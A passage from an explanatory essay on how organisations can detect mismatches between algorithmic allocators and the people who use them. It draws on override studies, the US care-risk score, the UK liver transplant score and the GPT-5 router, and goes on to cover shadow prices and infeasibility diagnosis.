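A low override rate isn't reassuring either. Westin's controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. He suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate what they were accepting. An allocator's hidden constraints also tend to bind on busy days, when the operator has the least time to object. Anyone comparing override rates before and after a software change should therefore compare days with similar workloads.

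In the follow-up by Westin and his co-authors, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions. Two controllers agreed in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they did not agree with, so the log did not record their disagreement. One commented that there was no reason to distrust the advice. The evidence is thin because it comes from 20 decisions, and the controllers' ratings at the time showed general agreement with the advice. A second group, of nine trainees, accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions based on their own methods and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

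Researchers call it complacency when people adopt a machine's proposals without questioning them, which even experts who know the machine's limits may do. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, studied it in factory scheduling, where companies often let software build the schedule and leave people only to repair it. They distinguished comprehensible results from comprehensible algorithms, though an interface designer might call both "transparency". A result is comprehensible if it presents the schedule in the way the human scheduler expects to read it, and an algorithm is comprehensible if it is simple enough that its workings don't hide important constraints.

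Schedulers needed comprehensible results to achieve good production performance and limit complacency. When the algorithms were made comprehensible, performance was poor because understanding them took the schedulers so much effort. So an operator who approves everything may have reasonably judged that checking would take longer than it is worth. The findings also suggest that a dispatcher will check (6, 4) more carefully if the screen shows hours by district in a familiar layout than if it explains how the search works.

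Approval times can reveal that an operator isn't checking plans, but only in extreme cases. Controllers in Westin's study took an average of 4.7 seconds to accept advice and 6.9 seconds to reject it, so quick approvals were normal even among people who rejected a third of what they saw. But a dispatcher who approves a 200-line roster in five seconds can't have read it. A training exercise that includes a deliberately faulty plan gives better evidence, because it shows whether the operator would notice the fault.

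### When different weights cost trust

Trust seems a more direct measure, since an organisation can ask operators how much they trust the allocator. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) examined how trust depends on whether a person and a robot give the same weight to competing goals. In their simulation, a person searches a series of sites that may contain a threat. At each site, a robot recommends either going straight in or waiting for an armoured vehicle. Going in unprotected loses 10 points of health if there is a threat, and waiting loses 10 points of time. The person and the robot each put a weight w on health and 1 − w on time, but they may use different values of w.

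A little algebra shows when the two will disagree. If the chance of a threat is p, going straight in has an expected cost of 10wp, and waiting costs 10(1 − w). Waiting is therefore better when

p > (1 − w)/w.

A person with w = 0.7 wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat exceeds about 43%. For a robot with w = 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 100%, so it never recommends waiting. The two therefore disagree only at sites where the chance of a threat is above about 43%.

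In the simulation, trust stayed high when few sites contained threats, even if the weights differed, but a cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot lost trust when threats were common. A difference in weights can therefore stay hidden when threats are rare, much as a cap on district A stays hidden on a 7-hour day. A year of good trust ratings from such conditions doesn't show that the operator and the allocator agree.

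Trust can also fall when the weights match. Bhat and colleagues found that it was generally very low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. Suppose both have w = 0.9, so that waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 11%. If the chance is 30%, both would choose to wait, but seven times out of ten there is no threat and the wait seems wasted. The model assumes, plausibly, that the person judges each recommendation by what happened rather than by what was likely, so the simulated person loses trust in a robot that made the same choice they would have made. A dispatcher whose allocator keeps a crew in reserve for storms may come to distrust it for the same reason during a dry month.

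The researchers then ran an experiment in which 24 students each completed three missions. Each mission had 40 sites, 23 of which had threats. In two missions the robot based its advice on fixed weights. In the third it adjusted its weights to fit the student's choices.

| Average result | Fixed weights, first version | Fixed weights, second version | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
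| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Performance by the student's own priorities | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted similarly whatever the robot recommended. If so, the students were making up for the mismatch with their own effort. An organisation that tracked only results would have missed the mismatch. The dispatcher in the crew-hours case is in a worse position, because nobody can work around a permit limit they don't know about.

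Trust ratings also reflect how people feel about software in general. In the follow-up study, experienced controllers saw identical solutions labelled as coming from either a colleague or automation. They rated the "human" ones as slightly safer and closer to what they would have done themselves. The study had so few participants that this is only a hint, but if trust falls right after a company announces that a plan now comes from an algorithm, the fall may be unrelated to the plan itself.

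### Refusals that come from annoyance

Some refusals give no information about whether the proposal suits the person refusing it. *Annoyance Modeling in Cooperative Personnel Scheduling* (Attig, Varga and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12 employees who share two machines and each have four jobs to run over five days. The scheduling software starts from everyone's preferred times and then, over several rounds, asks people whether they could move a job to a time that would lower costs. A simulated employee answers truthfully until their annoyance passes a personal limit, and from then on rejects every request, including those that would have suited them.

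In one version of the model, each request that an employee accepts adds 0.5 to their annoyance and each one they reject adds 2. Someone with a limit of 5 stops cooperating after three rejections, but could accept ten requests and still cooperate. Rejections add more because a request that someone has to turn down can suggest that the software ignored what they already told it. The software treats each refusal as information about when the person is available. Once an annoyed employee starts rejecting everything, the software plans around constraints that don't exist, and its next proposals are likely to be worse.

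One study used 45,360 simulated runs to compare software that limited the number of questions with software that weighed the expected annoyance of each question against the saving. The second kind performed better when settings were badly chosen. At one such setting, its costs were 10.4% lower with less tolerant employees and 8.6% lower with more tolerant ones. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how annoyance works, which the study did not test on people.

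In a log, refusals caused by a mismatch should depend on what the plan contains, while refusals caused by annoyance should become more frequent as requests pile up. If a dispatcher approves a plan at eight in the morning and rejects a nearly identical one at eleven, after a dozen other requests, the number of requests is the likelier cause.

### Workarounds

In a workaround, the operator gets a different result without recording an override. A dispatcher might mark a routine repair as urgent so that the allocator sends a crew to it. This takes some effort, so it probably reflects a real objection, but the log now falsely shows an urgent repair that the allocator handled well.

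Workarounds are much older than current software. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, reviews field studies of factory schedulers, including one of a circuit-board plant where the official scheduling procedure differed from the real one. The scheduler there relied on a network of informants and, for political reasons, kept more than one schedule. MacCarthy argues that drawing up a schedule may be a small part of the job compared with getting the right materials, people and machines in place to carry it out. Schedulers therefore often prefer a plan that is easy to carry out, and after a breakdown they try to stay close to the existing one. A formula that minimises average completion time includes neither preference. MacCarthy also doubts that anyone can list every relevant constraint when the software draws up the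 schedule. An operator's private spreadsheet may therefore be part of the ordinary work of making a plan feasible rather than a sign of resistance.

Operators can have mixed motives for overriding an allocator, as a dispute at Amazon shows. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report based on the company's internal documents and messages. Amazon is testing software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers out of overstaffed areas. The documents project savings of nearly 7 million labour hours a year. Some managers overrode the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the software off. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, the documents also describe managers who overstaffed areas, exploited loopholes and edited time records to hide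 hours.

A count of overrides would group together different kinds of problem. Some of the managers' complaints concerned facts that the software lacked. They said that it overreacted to brief dips in package volume, and one asked whether it accounted for a large, strong colleague being much better at "chasing" than a 67-year-old who weighed under 100 pounds. Other managers seem to have had a different goal from the software. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes them resisting recommendations that threatened to leave their own area with too few people, whereas the software was balancing the whole building. There were also defects. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* mentions workers left without tasks while the company's systems synchronised.

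Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a few US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. Whoever is right about the rest, hidden hours would be a problem if the software estimates staffing needs from edited time records, because it will underestimate the hours worked and recommend too few people next time.

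### Who is right when an operator overrides

Suppose the allocator uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with no cap and proposes (8, 2), and the dispatcher changes the plan to (5, 5). The dispatcher may know that a road closure limits A to 5 hours of work today, or may believe that the two districts deserve equal weight. On a 10-hour day, both reasons lead to the same override.

The change lowers the score from 1.80 to 1.61 by the allocator's formula, so a report on overrides would record a loss of 0.19. That would be wrong if the road is closed, because three of the 8 hours in A would have been wasted. The original plan would then have been equivalent to (5, 2), which scores only 1.43, so the override gained 0.18. If the road is open and the dispatcher simply wants equal treatment, the change is a loss of 0.19 by the allocator's formula but a gain of 0.22 by the dispatcher's. Which formula the organisation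 should use can't be determined from the log, and that decision belongs to whoever has the authority to set priorities.

The two reasons do lead to different plans when the number of hours changes.

| Hours available | Allocator (A, B) | Dispatcher who knows A can take only 5 hours | Dispatcher who weighs A and B equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 10 | (8, 2) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
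| 20 | (16, 4) | (5, 15) | (10, 10) |

A disagreement about a limit disappears on a short day, as with the allocator's cap. The dispatcher who knows about the road closure should also stop overriding when the road reopens, and colleagues who know about the closure should make the same change.

A what-if query gives a quicker answer. The dispatcher enters a limit of 5 hours for A and runs the allocator again. If it returns (5, 5) and the dispatcher is satisfied, the disagreement was about a fact. If the dispatcher still wants a different plan, the disagreement involves something else, such as a goal. The same approach works when the operator, rather than the allocator, lacks a fact. A dispatcher who changes (6, 4) to (8, 2) and changes it back after learning about the permit never disagreed with the allocator's priorities.

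Official scores can be a poor measure of such choices even in a careful experiment. In a study by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, six mission planners applied their own criteria for risk and distance. They had up to 15 minutes to plan, so haste probably doesn't explain their lower scores on the official measures. They gave their highest ratings to the interface that offered the most control over the formula, and trusted its plans more.

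At the warehouses of the Alibaba Group, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. When packers switched boxes, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, according to a presentation on the study by Imdahl. Sun and colleagues separate cases where the packer had a better solution, because they knew something the algorithm didn't, from cases where the packer could not or would not follow a complicated instruction exactly.

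Departures of the second kind are hard to classify as either private information or different goals. The original algorithm aimed to fill boxes efficiently. A packer who gives up on a tight arrangement may be avoiding effort, or may have found that a person can't reproduce it in a reasonable time, a constraint the model lacks. Sun and colleagues tested a remedy that works in either case. They trained a program to predict which packages would lead packers to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The new algorithm reduced the share of targeted packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time for those packages by 4.5%. The overrides therefore contained information that could improve the plan, even though each one had slowed the work. However,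 most of the switching remained, and a shorter packing time doesn't show that the larger boxes were worth their extra material and shipping space.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested whether overrides help in two field experiments covering around 700,000 products at one of Europe's largest e-commerce companies, where staff can override the prices that an algorithm sets. Some overrides improved the company's commercial performance and others harmed it, a difference that an average over all of them would have hidden. The researchers could also predict which overrides would help, so a company could keep those and filter out the rest. But if an employee changes a price for a reason that the company's performance figures don't capture, the filter will block the change as an error.

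A consistent pattern of overrides doesn't show why operators make them either. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers who received automatic ordering advice constantly postponed recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended nothing. The study links such behaviour to bias, but a manager who wanted deliveries on days with enough staff to unpack them might leave a similar record. A company would need to ask the managers, or compare stores with different staffing, to find out which explanation is correct.

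The Amazon documents count a drop in interventions by managers as a measure of success for 2026, and one argues that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow it. Overrides do make accuracy harder to measure, because nobody sees how the original plan would have worked. But forcing managers to comply would reduce the number of interventions even if the software kept sending workers to the wrong places. A company can compare the software's plans with managers' changes by enforcing the plan on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers change it on the others, as long as it judges both by what happened on the warehouse floor and managers can always stop an unsafe plan.

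## Auditing allocators already in use: three cases

An organisation can learn from overrides only if operators can override the allocator and can tell when they should. In a US care programme, doctors saw patients' scores but had little reason to doubt them. British transplant surgeons could turn down a liver but not redirect it to another patient. ChatGPT users could not tell which model had answered them. The mismatches were found by other methods, which an auditor can reuse.

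### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

US health systems run care-management programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so many systems buy software to score patients, then offer places to those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, slides on the study, health systems apply the software to 70 million patients a year. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

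The hospitals wanted to find the people who were going to be sickest. The software instead predicted how much each person's care would cost, and its predictions were accurate. Cost depends on how sick people are, but also on whether they get the care they need, and the US spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and $800 on patients in another. At a predicted cost of $4,000, a patient in the first group has four conditions and a patient in the second has five. Even a perfect forecast of cost would give these two patients the same score, so a more accurate model would not help.

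The researchers found the gap by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation behind this estimate replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

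This comparison showed that the ranking was wrong, and a second test traced the error to the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients and the same inputs, which did not include race, and changed only the label. This nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3%, from 14.1% when the model predicted total cost to 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The share was 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable cost, such as the cost of emergency visits.

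The 26.7% and 46.5% figures come from different corrections. The simulation swapped patients according to illnesses already on record, while the retrained model had to predict illness.

The doctors who reviewed borderline patients corrected only a small part of the bias. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predicted health with predicted cost. On the manufacturer's national data, it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The trial's success doesn't mean that every client switched. A hospital that buys a risk score in 2026 still needs to ask what the score predicts, because a ranked list of patients doesn't show this.

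This is a clear case of a wrong objective. No rule kept Black patients out. With twice as many places, the programme would have reached more patients in both groups, but it would still have put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients at the new cut-off.

### A liver score with a five-year horizon

In March 2018 the UK began offering most livers donated after brain-stem death through a single scheme, the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS). NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, runs it. When a liver becomes available and no higher-priority patient needs it, software ranks most of the adults on the non-emergency list by a Transplant Benefit Score. The hospital treating the top-ranked patient can accept or decline the liver, but NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) allows it to accept only for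 that patient. A surgeon can therefore override the ranking by refusing a liver, but not by giving it to someone the surgeon thinks needs it more.

NHS Blood and Transplant's public description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains that the liver goes to the patient who will benefit most, which should increase the life-years gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The policy defines benefit as expected survival with that liver minus expected survival without a transplant. A reader would probably assume that both estimates cover the rest of the patient's life.

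They stop at five years. A 2020 paper for the authority's liver advisory group, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes the score as the difference between estimated five-year survival after a transplant and estimated survival on the list. If T₁ is the number of years a patient would live with the transplant and T₀ the number without it, the score is in effect

E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)],

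where E means the average over what might happen and min means the smaller of the two numbers. Every year after the fifth counts for nothing.

The effect is easiest to see with two invented patients whose futures are certain.

| Years | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 32.5 | 11.25 |
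| Gain within five years | 2.5 | 4.25 |

The younger patient would gain nearly three times as many years but gets the lower score. Extending the horizon to ten years would not reverse the order, since the younger patient's gain would be 7.5 and the older patient's 9.25. The younger patient comes out ahead only when the horizon exceeds 13.75 years.

Real predictions follow the same pattern. For patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit between 2002 and 2023, the median predicted survival after a transplant was 1,599 days for those aged 60 or over and 1,573 for those aged 25 to 49. Without a transplant, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The older group's median score was 1,317 and the younger group's was 706, although the groups did not differ in severity on standard measures of liver disease. Five years is 1,826 days, so someone predicted to live 861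 days without a transplant could not score above 965 even if the operation were certain to succeed.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that, as a further consequence, the predicted outcome after a transplant hardly affects the ranking. Most recipients survive for five years (83% of adults in the non-emergency group, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*), so the prediction is nearly the same for everyone. The score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant, even though the scheme's supporters had presented its estimate of survival after a transplant as the improvement over earlier methods.

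Younger patients waited longer even under the old system. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (August 2023) reported that people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days before the change, about 40 days more than people over 60. The gap had since grown to 156 days.

Having cancer could also lower a patient's score. The score used one set of models for patients with liver cancer and another for patients without it, each based on different people's records. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else. The patients' chances of an offer fell because the models predicted that cancer improved survival without a transplant, by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one. If a patient's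 predicted survival on the list rises from 400 days to 832 and nothing else changes, the score falls by 432.

During the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model's coefficients looked reasonable on their own, so the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models.

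#### How people found the problems

During the 2015 consultation on the scheme, a patient group had warned that a five-year limit would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. The authority's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and the advisory group agreed in November 2019 to investigate.

Individual patients had less information. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a 2023 Financial Times investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it. She found no way for a doctor to override it and no appeals process, and officials repeatedly told her she would not understand the explanation. She eventually found a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team. By entering details for different patients, she could see how much age mattered without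 knowing the statistics behind it.

Some doctors could partly compensate for the score, because hospitals still choose which of their patients receives a liver from a donor who died after their heart stopped. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its statement, *NLOS*, calls the hospitals' discretion a lifeline for some people with the disease. That discretion also makes the mismatch harder to measure, because total transplants by age include the cases in which doctors worked around the ranking.

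#### The authority's reply and the position in 2026

Olive McGowan, the authority's chief nurse, told the BBC that the priority had to be preventing deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another. There is evidence that the scheme met McGowan's aim. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the list fell in the scheme's first two years without worse survival after transplants. Later results are more mixed. The share of patients who died or became too ill within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

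Menon's point is true of any fixed supply of livers, but it supports every ranking equally. McGowan's is stronger, since a public body may reasonably put preventing imminent deaths ahead of gaining life-years. But then it should tell patients that the score measures urgency. The working group set up in 2013 had aimed for the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from registration. A five-year horizon hides how far those two aims conflict for younger patients.

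Clinicians defended the score's treatment of cancer in a letter to The Lancet, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the clinicians' argument is that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not justify predicting that a given patient will live longer because a tumour has appeared.

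The authority updated the score's estimates in October 2022, almost three years after agreeing to investigate. Narayanan and colleagues describe this update as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 the authority also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Neither change altered the five-year horizon. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked for an independent review of the calculation and of the weight given to age. A review committee then drafted recommendations that went further. According to PSC Support's statement, they included an end to the unadjusted use of age, a score based on need that takes account of quality of life, an appeals process and a calculator for anyone affected.

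Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. By then, the authority's statisticians were studying the likely effects of the recommendations, NHS Blood and Transplant reported. Progress may be slow, because some changes agreed under the old scheme had waited more than five years, according to PSC Support. Meanwhile, staff adjust parts of the ranking by hand. Under a procedure that NHS Blood and Transplant issued in March 2026, they add points for certain diagnoses, including a childhood liver cancer, so that those patients appear in the agreed order.

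The five-year horizon is a flaw in the objective, although a patient could easily mistake it for a hidden constraint. A 30-year-old who never gets an offer may suspect an age limit, but no rule bars offers to patients that age. The horizon leaves out most of what that patient would gain from a transplant. In the cancer problem, the models wrongly estimated what would happen to a patient without a transplant, which is an error of fact that a better objective would not have fixed.

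### How much computing a ChatGPT question received

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it combined a fast model for most questions with a slower one, GPT-5 Thinking, that reasons at length before answering. A program called a router chose which model received each request. The router allocated computing time, and users were its operators only in a loose sense, because they could reject an answer and ask again but did not see the routing decision beforehand.

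According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Once users reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models took over. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking themselves. OpenAI's guide for workplace users, also titled *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), said they no longer had to choose the right model.

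A user would reasonably expect the router to choose whichever model gave the best answer. OpenAI did not publish the router's objective function, so outsiders can't check whether it did. The published training signals do not include cost, but a company that runs a cheap model and an expensive one has an obvious reason to consider it. Suppose a router uses the slow model only when it predicts that model will raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points. A user who would wait a minute for a gain of 5 points will disagree with the router's choice whenever the gain is between 5 and 10. The threshold works like the shadow price of computing time, and it could rise when the servers are busy.

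The signals could also conflict. People may prefer a quick, confident answer to a correct one, and correctness is measurable only for questions with checkable answers. Records of users switching models cover only people who could choose a model. Free users could not select GPT-5 Thinking from the menu, so they could show dissatisfaction only by rewording the question or giving up.

Users complained almost immediately that some answers were worse than those of the models they were used to, five of which GPT-5 had replaced as the default. Fortune (2025) covered the backlash on 12 August and quoted William Falcon, head of the AI platform Lightning AI, who pointed out that routing was an old idea and that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out its use in GPT-4. Users could therefore see that the answers had changed, but not whether routing was the reason.

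A fault in the automatic switch was part of the explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the day after the launch that the switch had been out of action for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to change how it chose between models and to show more clearly which model was answering. Within about a week, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users and added a menu offering Auto, Fast and Thinking. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model. They then got the fast model unless they asked for more reasoning.

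OpenAI had described the router as temporary, and its *GPT-5 system card* mentions a plan to combine the fast and slow models into one. The company has since released newer models, and its launch post for GPT-5 now directs readers to the latest of them. Findings about the 2025 router are therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT divides computing time in 2026. A single model can also use more or less computation on a question, so merging the two would move the allocation decision inside the model without removing it.

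Of the three systems, this one comes closest to having a hidden constraint. OpenAI announced that usage limits existed, but a user who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether a limit had taken effect, the router had misjudged the question, or the switch was broken. There isn't enough public information to show that the objective was wrong.

A paying user could still have narrowed down the cause. If a question gets a poor answer under automatic routing and a good one from GPT-5 Thinking, the routing is probably at fault. If both answers are poor, the problem is more likely the model. If the automatic answer gets worse only after heavy use, the limit is the most likely cause. Each test needs to be repeated several times, because the same model can answer the same question differently.

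### An audit recipe

An auditor should first choose a measure of what the operator wants that is separate from the number the allocator predicts or maximises, then check whether cases with the same score are also equal on that measure. For the care programme, the measure was illness. For livers, it could be life-years gained or deaths on the list, and the auditor should report both if the organisation claims to pursue both. For the router, it could be accuracy on questions with known answers.

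The separate measure needs checking too. A count of diagnosed conditions depends on patients having seen a doctor, so it can understate illness in the same group as the cost measure did. It therefore helps to include test results, such as blood pressure readings, alongside diagnoses. If the auditor can retrain the model, changing only the label will show how much of the gap comes from what the model predicts.

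The auditor should then check whether any inputs or the outcome are truncated or capped. Time horizons are easy to miss because they often appear only in a definition. It helps to count how many cases reach the limit. When 83% of patients survive to the end of the scored period, the ranking leaves out most of the differences in their later survival. The auditor can recalculate the ranking with other limits, but should try large changes as well as small ones. For the two invented liver patients, an auditor who extended the horizon from five years to ten would find the same order and might wrongly conclude that the limit was harmless.

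Finally, the auditor should check which groups or tasks never receive the resource. Averages can hide these groups, as the overall death figures for the liver list did. Results for small groups need careful interpretation, because chance alone can leave a small group with nothing. If each of 20 patients has an independent 10% chance of an offer, there is about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of them gets one. Changing one characteristic of a simulated case is a cleaner test, and Attia and colleagues used it to expose the cancer problem. The test also helps when the formula is public, because the liver score's two sets of coefficients looked harmless until someone compared their results.

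When a group never wins an allocation, the cause may be a rule rather than a low score. Until December 2026, the UK placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times as long as adults, and that the authority was changing the order after pressure from doctors and families. A comparison of waiting times would have flagged both the children who needed hearts and the young adults who needed livers, but better predictions of benefit could not have helped the children while the rule put adults first. To tell a rule from a score, the auditor can use test cases that vary the amount of the resource, as with the dispatcher's 7-hour and 20-hour days.

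All of these checks should use the live system's results, because the live system may differ from the written policy. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared by name in the rankings, and the authority removed it eight days later.

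## Showing the operator the constraints that shaped a plan

The liver patient learned how much her age counted by entering invented patients into a web calculator. An operator shouldn't have to experiment like that, because the allocator already has every constraint in its model and can report which ones affected the plan. The dispatcher who expected (8, 2) and got (6, 4) needed only one line on the screen, such as "District A has reached its permit limit of 6 hours." Designers can produce that line in several ways, which take different amounts of work and answer different questions.

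### Binding constraints and their prices

The easiest method is to list the limits that the plan has reached. In the crew-hours case, these are the day's total of 10 hours and the 6-hour cap on A. The dispatcher already knew about the total, so the cap must explain the surprise.

The allocator can also show a shadow price next to each limit. The cap's shadow price is 0.083 per hour, as worked out earlier. The total's is 0.2/4, or 0.05 per hour, because any extra hour goes to B while A is at its cap. An extra hour on the permit is worth more than an extra hour of crew time, which a dispatcher would want to know before paying for overtime. In both cases, though, a full extra hour is worth less than the shadow price. Raising the cap from 6 to 7, for example, changes the plan to (7, 3) and adds about 0.066 to the score, a fifth less than the cap's shadow price.

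*pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) presents a software library that reports binding constraints and their shadow prices for models written in five modelling languages, and describes two ways in which these prices can mislead. First, a plan made of whole units, such as crews or vehicles, has no shadow prices. Most of the programs Fellahi tried return an error or nothing when a user requests one, but HiGHS, an open-source solver, returns 0, which an operator could take to mean that loosening the limit would not help. Second, prices can be ambiguous when more constraints meet at the best plan than are needed to determine it. On a standard test problem, three solvers found the same best score but attached the prices to different constraints, so a company that switched solvers could see a different constraint listed first. The library withholds any price that it can't justify.

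When a plan must assign whole units, a limit can affect it even if the plan stays below that limit. Fellahi's example assigns five tasks to three production lines. The cheapest plan costs 43 and uses 3 of line A's 6 units of capacity. The task worth moving to line A needs 4 units, one more than the line has left. With a capacity of 7, the cost falls to 41.

The dispatcher would have the same problem if crews could visit A only in four-hour shifts. A second shift would bring A to 8 hours, over the cap, so the allocator returns (4, 6), which leaves A 2 hours below the cap. Raising the cap to 7 hours wouldn't change the plan, but removing it would change the plan to (8, 2). The allocator can find such a constraint only by solving again without it. Doing this for thousands of constraints may take too long, but it is practical for the few that are relevant to an operator's question.

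### When no plan fits

On some days no plan meets every hard constraint. Suppose the dispatcher must send at least 6 of the 10 hours to A, where a hospital has priority, and at least 5 to B under a contract. A solver will return "infeasible", which doesn't help the dispatcher fix the problem.

The usual next step is to find an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that can't all be met together but can be if any one is removed. According to *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025), the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi can both find such a set. A simple method, the deletion filter, removes each constraint in turn and puts it back only if removing it makes a plan possible.

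The dispatcher's model has four constraints: the total, the cap on A and the two minimums. Removing the total makes (6, 5) possible, so the total goes back. Removing the cap still leaves minimums that add up to 11 hours on a 10-hour day, so the cap stays out. Removing either minimum makes a plan possible, so both go back. The dispatcher learns that the total and the two minimums conflict, and that the permit's cap on A is not part of the conflict.

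The set doesn't show which rule to change, and there may be other sets like it. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and that the one CPLEX returns is usually but not always the smallest.

Chen and colleagues search for the smallest total adjustment that would make a plan possible. In the dispatcher's case, changing any one of the three rules by an hour would be enough, so the size of the adjustment doesn't show which rule to change. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most repair methods because they often overlook the user's preferences and the model's original goals.

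Some small repairs produce unworkable plans. In a supply chain example from *OptiRepair* (2026), relaxing a capacity limit makes the problem solvable but lets one stage order ten times what it can physically handle. The system therefore first makes the model solvable, then checks whether the solution makes operational sense. A simpler safeguard is to record which limits someone could change, such as the terms of a contract, and which no one could, such as the time it takes to drive to district A.

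### Answering "why not my plan?"

On most days a plan exists, but the operator expected a different one. The allocator can then give a contrastive explanation, which is an account of why it chose this plan over the one the operator expected. The simplest way to produce one is to add the operator's choice as a constraint and solve again.

"Why not (8, 2)?" has no solution because the plan exceeds the cap on A by 2 hours. The allocator can then drop the cap, solve again and report that the cap lowers the score by about 0.092. "Why not (5, 5)?" has a solution, but it scores 1.61 instead of 1.71. As when the software scores a proposed plan, a banned plan points to a constraint, while an allowed plan with a lower score points to the weights.

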